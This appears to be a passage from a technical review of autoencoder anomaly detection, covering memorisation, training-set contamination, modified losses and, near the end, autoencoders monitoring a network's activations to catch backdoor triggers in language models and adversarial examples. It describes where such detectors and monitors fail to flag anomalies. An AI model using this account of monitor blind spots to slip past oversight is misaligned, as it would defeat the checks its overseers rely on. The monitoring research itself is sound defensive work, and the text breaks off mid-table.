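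Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained a fully connected network on 500 photographs until its error fell below 10⁻⁸. By the eigenvalue test, all 500 were attractors. They then iterated the network from 40,000 new photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and found no attractor other than the training images. Other networks stored 2,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 small greyscale photographs.

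The count depended strongly on the size of the network. Out of 100 training digits, these were attractors:

| Depth | Width 128 | Width 256 | Width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| 11 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 21 | 56 | 68 | 75 |
| 31 | 92 | 90 | 99 |

All these widths are below the 784 pixels of a digit, so a bottleneck does not prevent memorisation. However, most examples became attractors only in networks far deeper than the simple detectors described so far, and few engineers would train a detector to an error of 10⁻⁸.

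In the 2019 experiments, some networks turned arbitrary images into training examples in a single pass. A 14-layer network trained on 20 digits output one of those digits, and a convolutional network trained on ten colour photographs output one of those photographs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues call such training examples superattractors.

Fitting an example exactly does not make it an attractor. The 2020 paper proves that a network with one hidden layer can have infinitely many weight settings that fit an example without making it an attractor. Gradient descent tends not to produce them. For a single training example and a special choice of starting weights, the paper gives a formula for the largest eigenvalue. With two sigmoid units it is 0.263, so a small displacement along the example shrinks to about a quarter of its size in one pass. A displacement at right angles to the example vanishes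 in one pass, because this network can output only multiples of the example.

### One training example, several outcomes

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019), in *Identity Crisis*, trained networks to copy a single image of a 7 and then gave them other digits, pictures of clothing and simple patterns. Every network could have represented the identity function. All of them copied the 7, but their other outputs differed:

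| Network | Output for an unfamiliar image |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, one layer | The part of the image that resembles the 7, plus noise |
| Fully connected, many layers | Close to the 7 |
| Convolutional, up to about 5 layers | Close to the image itself |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | The edges in the image |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | The 7 |

Used as an anomaly detector, a network that always outputs the 7 it was trained on would flag everything unlike that image, including almost every other 7, while the shallow convolutional network would flag hardly anything.

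The noise in the first row comes from the random starting weights. Training changes only how the layer treats the direction of the 7, so the network still applies its initial random matrix to all perpendicular directions. On average, this makes the error of an unfamiliar input larger than it would be if the weights had started at zero.

A convolutional layer can learn to copy its input from a single training image because it applies the same small filter everywhere. A 5 × 5 filter has only 25 weights, and an image of a digit with 784 pixels gives one equation per pixel. If the patches of the image are varied enough, the only filter that satisfies all these equations is the one that copies the central pixel.

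Memorising a whole image is harder for a convolutional network, because every part of the output has to depend on every part of the input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that a linear convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters needs at least s − 1 layers to memorise an arbitrary image of s × s pixels, or 27 layers for a 28 × 28 digit. Adding filters does not lower this minimum. In their experiments, networks that shrank the image between layers memorised images with far fewer layers.

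More data did not remove these differences. After training on 60,000 digits, all three networks that Zhang and colleagues compared copied new digits and blends of two digits well. On images unlike digits, only the 20-layer convolutional network came close to copying its input. The two fully connected networks would therefore probably detect such images better, although they would miss the blends.

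### Contraction and reconstruction error

A large anomaly score requires eigenvalues well below 1, while an attractor only requires them to be below 1. Suppose that near a training example the network multiplies every displacement by c, and that an input lies at distance 1 from the example.

| Rate c | Distance moved in one pass | Reconstruction error | Passes until within 0.01 of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
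| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 90 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 2 |

Both networks have memorised the example, since repeated passes lead back to it. But the anomaly score uses only one pass, and at a rate of 0.95 that pass returns the displaced input almost unchanged. Similarly, in the network that stored 2,000 digits, one pass looked much like the identity function for some new digits, yet repeated passes ended at a training digit.

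Radhakrishnan and colleagues prove that, for any training set, a two-layer ReLU network with enough hidden units can make every training example an attractor and still have an arbitrarily small average error on new data. Their proof constructs the weights, so it shows that such networks exist, but not that training will find them.

The rate can also differ between directions. A detector that replaces each input with the nearest point of the benign circle has an eigenvalue of 1 along the circle and 0 across it. Memorisation lowers the eigenvalue along the circle, which adds error to new benign points. Over-generalisation raises the eigenvalue across the circle, which makes anomalies harder to detect. A network with both eigenvalues at 0.95 has memorised its examples and is a poor detector.

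### The cost of strong memorisation

At the other extreme, suppose a network has memorised ten evenly spaced points on the unit circle so strongly that it returns the nearest of them for almost any input. Its reconstruction error is then the squared distance to the nearest training example, which is itself a widely used anomaly score. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that their network trained on 500 photographs recovered corrupted images at rates very similar to those of a nearest-neighbour rule. They suggest that large fully connected networks may divide the input space much as that rule does.

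The training errors are all zero. New benign points have an average error of 0.033, and the 99% quantile is 0.096. With the threshold set at that quantile, the detector catches the centre of the circle, which has an error of 1 and which PCA and Mahalanobis distance both missed. But suppose one of the ten training examples is at (1, 0). The anomaly (1.3, 0) then has an error of 0.09, which is below the threshold, so the detector misses it. An ideal detector would also give this anomaly an error of 0.09, but would catch it easily because benign points would have zero error.

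With memorisation, as with a code that is too narrow, rare benign inputs cause far more than their share of the false alarms. If the training set lacked one of the ten points, a benign input at that position would have an error of 0.38, four times the threshold. In practice, the missing point might represent a language that few customers use or a machine setting that occurs once a month.

### When networks stop memorising

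Much of the recent theory concerns diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step with a denoising autoencoder. In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse a small denoising autoencoder with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

If there are at least as many units as training examples, training can reach a solution in which each example has its own unit, whose weights are proportional to that example. With far fewer units than examples, it can reach one in which the units describe the main directions of variation within each group of examples. In a test, a network trained on five photographs of faces stored them in its weights, while one trained on 10,000 learned general features of faces. The proofs assume that the groups are well separated. They show that these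 solutions exist, but not that training always reaches them.

A network can also memorise one example while generalising on everything else. If the training data contain many copies of an example, that example can receive its own unit. An attack repeated many times in supposedly benign logs could therefore be stored as exactly as a common request.

*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes a stage between memorisation and generalisation. Diffusion models trained on small sets mostly produce copies of training images. As the set grows, spurious attractors appear, which match no training image, and eventually most of the generated images are new. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found spurious attractors in some of their autoencoders. An autoencoder returns any fixed point unchanged, so a spurious attractor has zero reconstruction error even though it matches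 no benign training example.

The amount of data a model needs depends on what it has to learn. In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) solve a linear model that generates new data from the covariance of n examples. In high dimensions, the highest cosine similarity between a generated sample and any training example is about √(2 log n / n). This is 0.68 for 10 examples and 0.12 for 1,000, so the model stops producing recognisable copies with relatively little data. Two models trained on separate data begin to produce similar outputs only once n is comparable to the number of dimensions.

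Even then, both models can miss an important direction. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in every direction but one, where it is 1 + β. Maillard and Goldt show that the leading direction estimated from the data is essentially unrelated to the true one until the number of examples exceeds the number of dimensions divided by β². In 4,096 dimensions, this takes 1,024 examples if β is 2, and 16,384 if β is 0.5. An engineer who trains two detectors on separate halves of the benign data might be reassured when they agree, even though neither has found that direction.

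Experiments on ordinary autoencoders suggest that memorisation can come from a narrow code as well as from too many parameters. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, trained 30 convolutional autoencoders with codes of 2 to 512 numbers and found their attractors by repeated passes through each network. The networks with codes of 2 to 16 numbers had attractors that closely resembled training images, and they reconstructed new images worst. Networks with wider codes memorised less and made smaller errors. Fumero and colleagues argue that narrow networks memorise because they are so constrained that they can represent only a few images.

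The measure of memorisation is the cosine similarity between an attractor and the closest training image. A blurred, typical digit would also score quite high, so some of the networks may have collapsed to a few average images without storing particular ones. Either way, new benign images have larger reconstruction errors.

### Anomalies in the training set

The linear formula also shows how quickly a network learns anomalies that someone has mistaken for benign data. Suppose some of 1,000 training examples are displaced by 3 along the same direction, and ignore the small benign variation there. The more examples share the displacement, the larger the variance along that direction and the faster the network learns to copy it. With the same step size as before, a new anomaly of the same kind has these errors:

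| Anomalies among 1,000 examples | Error after 20 steps | Error after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 8.7 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

A few unnoticed anomalies in the training data therefore do little harm if training is short, which is consistent with what Hawkins and colleagues achieved with lightly contaminated data. After long training, even one is enough to prevent the detection of similar anomalies.

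The most systematic recent comparison is *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, by Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026). They used 449,919 readings from a water treatment testbed, each with 44 values, and trained 11 detectors on normal readings only. They then contaminated the training data in three ways: adding random attack readings, adding the attack readings closest to the normal average, and adding noise to some of the normal readings. The added or altered readings amounted to between 1% and 10% of the clean training set. They left the data for setting thresholds and for testing uncontaminated.

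Adding attacks harmed the detectors most, especially those that measure distances to neighbouring examples or local density. PCA was among the most stable, and the tuned neural detectors, which included two kinds of autoencoder, were in between. Noise had little effect, though Ozbek and colleagues tested only one noise level. Accuracy on clean data did not predict which detectors would be stable.

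The neighbour-based detectors are probably weak because a single stored attack can make a similar new one look normal. An autoencoder that had strongly memorised its training set should be vulnerable for the same reason. The test may exaggerate the effect, since for most detectors Ozbek and colleagues split individual readings, not whole attacks, between the training and test data, so an injected reading could come from the same attack as a test reading. But real contamination would probably also affect the data used to set the threshold, which would make detection worse.

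Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, use the speed of learning to find anomalies in the training data. They train a simple autoencoder on the contaminated data and record the cosine similarity between each example and its reconstruction during the first epochs. This similarity tends to change in unusual ways for anomalies, so a standard outlier detector can pick them out from the recorded values. They delete every flagged example and train the final anomaly detector on the rest. The method can be used without knowing how many anomalies there are.

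Across eight detectors and ten datasets, Masakuna and colleagues report average gains of 11.2% in F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection rate) and 7.3% in accuracy. In the best case, their method removed all of the contamination. It also deletes rare benign examples that the network learns slowly. In the linear calculation, ten legitimate examples displaced by 3 would follow the same path as ten attacks. Masakuna and colleagues accept this loss by assuming that unusual training examples are harmful noise. A detector trained on the cleaned data may raise more false alarms on rare legitimate inputs.

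### Stopping early

If a network learns common patterns first, stopping training early should limit both memorisation and the learning of hidden anomalies. In the linear example with 1,000 training examples, the errors after 20 steps were 33 on the training examples and 40 on new benign inputs, compared with 0 and 32 after full training.

The error on held-out benign data may not show when to stop training. In the linear network, the error of any input x after t steps is ‖(I − γS)ᵗx‖², which never rises during training if the step size γ is small enough. The held-out benign error therefore keeps falling, and so do the errors of anomalies. A nonlinear network's held-out error can rise when the network starts to overfit, but the rise may come too late or not at all, as in the experiment by You and colleagues on industrial products.

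Deep networks may also memorise from the start. Radhakrishnan and colleagues followed a convolutional network through 1,000 epochs and found that it mapped inputs to stored versions of its training images throughout, with the stored versions becoming more accurate over time. Fumero and colleagues tracked an autoencoder with a code of 128 numbers as it learned MNIST digits. It began with a single attractor, and its attractors resembled training images most closely in the first epochs. The resemblance weakened as the number of attractors grew and the error on new digits fell. Stopping that network early would have left it with more memorisation and larger errors on benign digits.

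## Training and scoring changes that make anomalies harder to reconstruct

Narrowing the code or stopping training early does not change the loss function, which does not depend on how the network reconstructs anomalies. Some researchers have changed the loss so that training also raises the error on inputs unlike the benign data. Others restrict what the decoder receives, or leave the autoencoder unchanged and compute a different score from it.

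### Treating the error as an energy

The normalised autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues turns the reconstruction error s(x) into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−s(x)/T) / Ω

T is a positive constant called the temperature, and Ω is the number that makes the total probability 1. Physicists use the same formula for a system with energy s(x). Training maximises the probability of the benign examples, which means minimising

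(average benign error)/T + log Ω

Ω is the integral of exp(−s(x)/T) over all possible inputs, so a low error on any input, benign or not, makes Ω larger. An ordinary autoencoder's loss has no such term.

In the two-sensor example, PCA has zero error along the whole diagonal, so exp(−s(x)/T) equals 1 along an infinite line and Ω is infinite. Yoon and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a linear normalised autoencoder instead learns a normal distribution with the covariance of the data, so its error is T/2 times the squared Mahalanobis distance. With T = 0.02, the network still discards the difference between the sensors, but it reproduces only 95% of an input's coordinate along the diagonal. The missing 5% is negligible for benign pairs but large for distant ones.

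| Input | PCA error | Error of the normalised version |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), an ordinary benign pair | 0 | 0.02 |
| (1, −1) | 2 | 2 |
| (100, 100) | 0 | 50 |
| Threshold for 1% false alarms | 0.066 | 0.092 |

Nobody can compute Ω directly for a nonlinear network, but training needs only its gradient. Each training step lowers the error on benign examples and raises it on samples drawn from the model's density p. If the network reconstructs an anomalous input well, p is high there, so that input should appear among the samples and training should raise its error.

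This works only if the sampler finds such inputs. The sampler takes repeated small steps that lower the error, adding random noise to each. A common shortcut is to start from benign examples and take only a few steps, but then the samples never reach low-error regions far from the data. Yoon and colleagues instead start from a random code and adjust it with noisy steps until its decoded output has a low error, then decode it and continue in the input space. Any input with a low error is close to its own reconstruction, which is an output of the decoder, so the decoder's outputs are a sensible place to start.

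With one digit held out at a time, this sampler gave an average AUROC of 0.955. Starting from benign examples gave 0.679, hardly better than an ordinary autoencoder's 0.677. The improvement therefore depends on the sampler as well as the new loss.

| Benign data | Anomalies | Ordinary autoencoder | Normalised autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other nine digits | 1 | 0.131 | 0.919 |
| Other nine digits | 9 | 0.537 | 0.934 |
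| CIFAR-10 photographs | Uniform grey images | 0.006 | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 0.175 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Faces | 0.655 | 0.887 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Clothing | 0.650 | 0.819 |

These are large improvements on the failures described earlier, including the bias towards simple images, but training is more delicate. On digits and photographs, Yoon and colleagues first had to train the network as an ordinary autoencoder, and they had to add a penalty to the loss to stop the samples' errors from growing without limit. They also used anomalies to choose their settings, though from different datasets than those used in the tests.

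### Comparing distributions instead of average errors

*Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) describes two ways this training can fail and a new loss that avoids them. The CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the large particle detectors at CERN, used 47,000 simulated jets from events that produce top quarks as benign data, with each jet described by eight numbers. The anomalies were simulated "semivisible" jets, in which some particles are hypothetical dark matter that the detector cannot record.

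An ordinary autoencoder with a code of six numbers had an AUROC close to 0.5 once its benign error reached its minimum. Codes of two to five numbers did no better. The AUROC was higher earlier in training, then fell as the benign error kept shrinking.

The normalised autoencoder's loss was the average error on benign jets minus the average error on samples. After the benign error stopped falling, training could still reduce this difference by raising the sample error indefinitely, and both errors eventually diverged. The CMS Collaboration then replaced the difference with its log cosh, which is smallest when the two averages are equal. Training became stable. After about 4,000 epochs the averages were still equal, but the AUROC began to fall because the network had started to reproduce inputs outside the benign data.

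Equal average reconstruction errors on benign inputs and the model's samples do not show that the samples are close to the data. For example, if every benign input is at 0, half the samples are at 0 and half are at 10, and every point has an error of 0.1, the two averages are equal even though half the samples are far from the data.

The Wasserstein distance does reflect the discrepancy. It is the smallest average distance that samples from one distribution have to move to match the other. Here it is 5, because half the samples have to move by 10. The Wasserstein normalised autoencoder uses this distance between benign examples and model samples as its loss. To adjust the weights, training has to compute how they affect each sample's final position through every step of the sampler.

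This version trained stably and detected the semivisible jets at least as well as the earlier normalised autoencoders, across a range of assumed dark matter properties. It did equally well when every hidden layer was wider than the input, so it did not need a bottleneck. It also worked in reverse, detecting top-quark jets after training on semivisible ones.

The AUROC was highest where the Wasserstein distance was lowest. Engineers can therefore use the distance, unlike the benign error, to decide when to stop training without needing any anomalies. However, the evidence comes from one family of simulated anomalies, and the distance is reliable only if the sampler has explored the model's low-error regions.

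Scoring a new input takes no more computation than with an ordinary autoencoder, but training can take up to ten times as long as for the earlier normalised version. High-dimensional data are a harder problem, because the error in estimating the distance from n examples shrinks no faster than about n^(−1/d) for data that fill d dimensions. Halving the error would take 256 times as many examples in eight dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. The CMS Collaboration suggests averaging the distance over one-dimensional projections, which avoids this growth in the number of examples, but leaves testing the idea to future work.

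### Denoising and push-pull training

Training can also use inputs that the engineer makes by damaging benign ones. The denoising autoencoder described earlier receives a perturbed input x̃ and learns to output the clean example x. The push-pull loss of Yamaç and colleagues adds a term that penalises outputs close to the perturbed input. If y is the output for x̃ and d is a distance, the loss is

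d(y, x) + max(0, α·d(x̃, x) − d(y, x̃))

The "pull" term, d(y, x), is the denoising loss. The "push" term is positive until the output's distance from the perturbed input is at least α times the clean example's distance from it. Setting α = 0 removes the push term and leaves a denoising autoencoder. In both cases, training also includes the ordinary reconstruction loss on clean examples.

On the unit circle, suppose the clean example is (1, 0) and the perturbed input is (1.3, 0). Three possible outputs have these losses:

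| Output for (1.3, 0) | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 0), a copy of the input | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| (1, 0), the clean example | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (0.7, 0), past the clean example | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At α = 1, the best output is the same as for denoising, but the loss for copying the input is twice as large. At α = 3, returning the clean example and overshooting it give the same loss. Overshooting to (0.7, 0) would raise the anomaly score of the perturbed input from 0.09 to 0.36.

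On photographs, most of the benefit of pushing appeared only above α = 1. With one CIFAR-10 class as the benign data, the average AUROC was 0.693 at α = 0, 0.695 at α = 1 and 0.713 at α = 2. Overshooting may be the reason, but Yamaç and colleagues explain the larger margin differently. They argue that real benign examples lie slightly off the ideal surface, so a perturbed input can be further from that surface than from its clean original.

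They also prove a lower bound on the error. If the push term for a perturbed input is at most ε, the output is at least α·d(x̃, x) − ε away from that input. The bound follows directly from the loss and covers only the perturbations sampled in training. On the circle, perturbations of length 0.3 never reach the centre, so the bound does not apply there. By contrast, the sampler of a normalised autoencoder searches for inputs with low error wherever they occur, although it may not find them.

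### A second autoencoder on the frozen code

Yamaç and colleagues then train an inner autoencoder on the codes of the first, in a procedure that they call nested manifold carving:

1. Train the outer autoencoder and freeze its weights.
2. Encode the benign examples.
3. Perturb those codes, or encode perturbed inputs, and train the inner autoencoder on them with the push-pull loss.
4. To score a new input, encode it, pass its code through the inner autoencoder, decode the result with the outer decoder, and compare the output with the input.

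The inner autoencoder can remove unusual combinations that the outer code retains, such as the code of a 1 when the benign digits are 4, 5 and 7. It cannot recover anything that the outer encoder has already discarded. These are the AUROCs for that choice of benign digits:

| Design | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Code of 2 numbers (Bouman and Heskes's design) | 0.866 |
| Code of 9 numbers | 0.893 |
| Denoising | 0.895 |
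| Push-pull | 0.897 |
| Inner autoencoder without push-pull | 0.893 |
| Inner autoencoder with push-pull | 0.909 |
| The same, with a sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
| The same, with parts of the input also masked in training | 0.929 |

All the designs below the first row have an outer code of 9 numbers, and this wider code accounts for 0.027 of the total gain of 0.063. An inner autoencoder with the ordinary loss adds nothing, because it can copy the code. Push-pull on the outer autoencoder alone adds 0.004. Most of the remaining gain comes from using push-pull at both levels together with the sparsity penalty.

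The benefit depends on which digits are benign. When the benign digits were 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9, adding the inner autoencoder raised the AUROC from 0.722 to 0.816, but the sparsity penalty reduced it to 0.782. When they were 1, 2, 5, 7 and 8, the inner autoencoder changed the AUROC only from 0.921 to 0.922. The inner autoencoder seems to help mainly when the digit 1 is among the anomalies.

### Benchmarks and damaged photographs

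Yamaç and colleagues also tested the method on standard one-class tasks, where one class is benign and the others are anomalies. The table gives average AUROCs, except for the heart-rhythm data, where it gives the F1 score.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Denoising | Push-pull | With inner autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.947 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| Clothing | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 0.949 |
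| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.690 | 0.693 | 0.713 | 0.717 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.686 | 0.689 |
| Heart rhythms (F1) | 0.608 | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.708 |

For the digits, the perturbations were made by cutting out patches, rotating them and pasting them elsewhere, rather than by adding plain noise. The results in the denoising column were obtained with the same perturbations, and for digits denoising achieves about four fifths of push-pull's improvement over the ordinary autoencoder.

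The researchers tested the network every 20 training steps on a validation set of both benign examples and anomalies, and kept the version that did best. They also chose α with a validation set. The scores therefore overstate what an engineer with only benign data could expect, although comparisons between the columns are fairer. On CIFAR-100, two methods that learn from transformed images instead of using an autoencoder's reconstruction error still did much better, scoring 0.787 and 0.788.

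The largest reported gain is on damaged photographs, where the average AUROC over 16 tests rose from 0.504 for an ordinary autoencoder to 0.941 for the full method.

| Damage | Tests | Ordinary | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 7 | 0.568 | 0.903 |
| Rain | 5 | 0.440 | 0.958 |
| Underwater haze | 3 | 0.295 | 0.985 |

Yamaç and colleagues describe these degradations as unseen, but the training perturbations included several kinds of blur as well as noise. The blurred test images differed from those mainly in being made by averaging successive video frames. Rain and haze were absent from training, but the benign images in those tests came from a different, very high-resolution collection, so some of the separation may reflect that collection's finer detail.

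Two tests use the same blurred photographs but different benign images, which gives an idea of how much the choice of benign images matters. The ordinary autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.411 against sharp versions of the same scenes and 0.162 against the high-resolution collection. The full method scored 0.985 and 1.000, so its success on this blur did not depend on the mismatch.

The method was worse than an ordinary autoencoder at detecting the faintest blur, with an AUROC of 0.600 against 0.727. It also reproduced sharp frames less accurately, at 43 dB compared with 63 dB, or about a hundred times the mean squared error. This loss of accuracy was worthwhile here because the errors on strongly blurred frames grew much more.

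### Rebuilding inputs from stored prototypes

*Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2019) restricts the information that reaches the decoder. The network stores prototype vectors learned from the benign data. It compares each new code with every prototype, gives the most similar ones the largest weights, and sets small weights to zero. The decoder receives only the weighted average of the prototypes, so it has to build its output from benign parts even when the input is an anomaly.

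How well this works depends on how many prototypes the network can combine. Suppose the memory contains ten evenly spaced points on the unit circle and the decoder returns whatever it receives. If the network can use only one prototype at a time, it behaves like the network that memorised ten such points, which flagged the centre as anomalous but had an average benign error of 0.033. If it can average two, it can combine (1, 0) with (−1, 0) and reproduce the centre exactly.

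More prototypes make the benign reconstructions more accurate. With 100 points on the circle, using one at a time, the average benign error falls to 0.0003. The number of prototypes needed grows quickly with the dimension of the surface, because halving the spacing between them takes about 2ᵏ times as many in k dimensions. Yoon and colleagues warn that a memory module can give benign inputs large errors, because it also limits the network's ability to generalise to them.

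Test results are mixed, as they were on Cai and colleagues' medical scans. In the one-class comparison by Yamaç and colleagues, a memory autoencoder had an average AUROC of 0.952 on digits, compared with 0.947 for their own ordinary autoencoder, but only 0.585 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.690. The networks may differ in other ways, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the memory.

### Adding the code to the score

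An engineer can also leave training alone and use the information in the code. Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, compute

a·D(x) + b·s(x)

where D(x) is the Mahalanobis distance of the code of x from the mean benign code, and a and b are weights. They argue that reconstruction error misses anomalies that lie near the learned range but have codes far from the benign ones, and they report that the combined score often detects anomalies better than the error alone.

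For the linear autoencoder, this is much like the earlier combination of the residual with Hotelling's T-squared, and it detects the pair (100, 100) just as easily.

The code distance is less useful for detecting anomalies in gaps between benign groups, for the same reason that Mahalanobis distance missed the centre of the circle. If two equally common groups have codes centred at −3 and 3, an anomaly halfway between them has a distance of 0. If the decoder also reproduces it well, both parts of the score are low. Measuring the distance to the nearest group would solve the problem in this example, but it requires an accurate description of the groups.

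Choosing the weights is also difficult. Without anomalies, an engineer can use the benign spreads of D and s to put them on the same scale, but cannot tell which should get more weight. In a separate analysis of the digits 4, 5 and 7, Yamaç and colleagues avoided a weighted sum by raising an alarm if either the image error or the change that the inner autoencoder made to the code exceeded its threshold. They set each threshold at about the 97% quantile to keep the combined false positive rate near 5%.

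The second test raised the share of 1s flagged from 12.3% to 60.4%. For 8s, it added only 0.6 percentage points, because the outer encoder had already discarded most of what made an 8 unusual. Together, the two tests missed 87.0% of the 9s.

Training changes can weaken scores based on the code. In all 16 configurations that Yamaç and colleagues trained with push-pull, the inner autoencoder moved anomalies closer to the benign groups in the code space. The median distance from an anomaly to the nearest group's centre fell by 2.4% to 21.0%. The benign groups also became tighter, but the anomalies moved closer even relative to the size of the nearest group. An engineer who combines push-pull with a code-based score should therefore measure distances on the outer code, before the inner autoencoder changes it.

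### Weighting the residual

The plain reconstruction error treats every output coordinate alike, although the network may reproduce some much more accurately than others. Let r = x − h(g(x)) be the residual, and let r̄ and R be its mean and covariance over held-out benign examples. A weighted score is

(r − r̄)ᵀR⁻¹(r − r̄)

Suppose the residual has two independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean zero and benign variances of 1 and 0.01. An anomaly adds 1, or ten standard deviations, to the lower-variance coordinate. The plain error rises by about 1, but the threshold for 1% false alarms is about 6.6, so the detector usually misses the anomaly. The weighted score rises by about 100, far more than its threshold of 9.2 for the same false-alarm rate, so the detector catches it.

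For PCA, this is the residual part of the squared Mahalanobis distance, and it has the same problem with tiny variances. The residual covariance matrix for a 784-pixel image has 307,720 distinct entries, so an engineer may have to estimate only the individual variances or add a constant to them.

Weighting helps detect anomalies that leave a small but unusual residual, but it cannot detect an anomaly that the network copies perfectly. Such an anomaly has a residual of zero, so its weighted score is also zero if the mean benign residual is zero. Blurred photographs pose a similar problem because they leave unusually small residuals.

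### Searching the code space for blind spots

Before relying on any of these detectors, an engineer can search for inputs that it would wrongly accept. Bouman and Heskes did not test their proposed search of the code space on codes too long for a grid, but the sampler of Yoon and colleagues does much the same thing, so such a search is feasible:

1. Choose many starting codes, both among the benign codes and well outside them.
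2. Decode each one, reconstruct the result, and adjust the code to lower the error.
3. Keep the outputs whose errors fall below the alarm threshold.
4. Compare each with the nearest benign examples, and inspect the ones that differ most.

The last step needs human judgement or a reliable measure of similarity to set aside legitimate outputs such as the slanted 1. If the inspection reveals a blind spot, the engineer can add the outputs from it to training as inputs that should have high error. A normalised autoencoder does this automatically, since training raises the errors of whatever the sampler finds.

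A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence. If one starting code in a thousand leads to a particular blind spot, a search with 1,000 independent starts has a 37% chance of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 starts.

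## Autoencoders trained on neural-network activations

To detect unusual behaviour in a neural network, an engineer can train an autoencoder on the network's activations instead of its inputs. The monitored network usually stays unchanged. All the failures described so far can still occur, and the engineer also has new choices to make, such as which layer to record and how to scale its dimensions.

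### Why activations instead of inputs

A language model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, and then produces harmful output that someone trained into it. The trigger may be one odd word in a long prompt, which is hard to tell from a rare name by looking at the text. But the trigger can change the output only by changing the model's activations. A layer's activations also have the same number of dimensions for every token, so they are easier to compare than prompts of different lengths.

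The idea is older than large language models. Image classifiers can mislabel adversarial examples, which are pictures changed too slightly for a person to notice. Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders*, argue that each layer can stretch distances, so a tiny change in the pixels may become a large one in the last layers. This improves detection only if the layer stretches the shift caused by an anomaly more than it stretches benign variation. If a layer multiplies everything by 10, the squared errors for benign and anomalous inputs both grow a hundredfold, and the two are no easier to tell apart.

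Lamb, Binas and colleagues (2018), in *Fortified Networks*, give a different reason. They expect the data to lie on flatter manifolds in deeper layers, where a small autoencoder can model them. They also warn that an anomaly may already look normal by the deepest layers. For example, an autoencoder trained on a classifier's final class probabilities could detect an anomaly only if the combination of probabilities was unusual. They therefore recommend using several layers.

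### Early tests on image classifiers

Lamb and colleagues inserted denoising autoencoders between the layers of a classifier and passed the cleaned activations on to the next layer. They mainly wanted to make the classifier more accurate on adversarial examples, but they also proposed using the reconstruction error as a warning signal. On MNIST digits, they divided the total error on adversarial examples by the total error on clean ones, for autoencoders of different capacities. As capacity shrank, this ratio stayed roughly constant for autoencoders on hidden layers but fell rapidly towards zero for autoencoders on the pixels.

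This supports the use of hidden layers, with some reservations. If adversarial and clean examples had equal errors, the ratio would be 1. A ratio near zero would mean that adversarial examples had much smaller errors than clean ones, which is stranger than the errors failing to distinguish the two. The full method also trains the autoencoders to turn adversarial activations into clean ones, so the result is weaker evidence about a detector trained only on benign data.

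The same paper includes an early test on a language model, a small recurrent network that predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time. After the network had generated 50 characters from its own output, the autoencoder's average error was 1.03 times its average on real text. The ratio was 1.12 after 180 characters and 1.34 after 300. The generated text was apparently drifting away from the training data, but such small increases in the average would be hard to detect in a single passage.

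Wójcik and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate autoencoder, with a code of 64 numbers, at the end of each main block. They trained the autoencoders only on normal images, then passed each one's reconstruction error and the norm of its code to another classifier, which made the final decision. In one version, this classifier was an isolation forest, which learns from normal data alone and flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest. In another, it was a support vector machine trained on both normal and adversarial images.

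These are the AUROCs for a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs, with five standard methods of making adversarial examples:

| Method | Benign training, error only | Benign training, both features | Training with adversarial images, both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.974 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| BIM | 0.912 | 0.949 | 0.999 |
| DeepFool | 0.832 | 0.782 | 0.914 |
| CW | 0.785 | 0.743 | 0.940 |
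| PGD | 0.698 | 0.773 | 0.940 |

The detectors in the last two columns use the same features from the same autoencoders. For CW, training the final classifier on adversarial images raised the AUROC from 0.743 to 0.940, so the features contained much more information than the benign-only detector could use. But part of the gap arose because the test counted images with random noise as normal, and only the supervised classifier was trained on such images.

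When both methods could learn from adversarial images, the autoencoders' full codes beat an earlier detector based on Mahalanobis distance in 26 of 30 comparisons. That advantage may not hold for detectors trained only on benign data.

### How one dimension can dominate the error

The reconstruction error sums squared differences across dimensions without rescaling them. This matters little for images, because all pixels share one range, but in a language model's activations a few dimensions often take much larger values than the rest.

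Suppose an activation has two dimensions, A and B, with benign standard deviations of 100 and 1. An autoencoder reproduces A with a typical error of 5 and B with a typical error of 0.5, and these errors are independent and normally distributed. An anomaly shifts B by 5, five times its benign standard deviation, and the autoencoder reproduces none of this shift.

| | Raw values | Each dimension divided by its standard deviation |
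|---|---|---|
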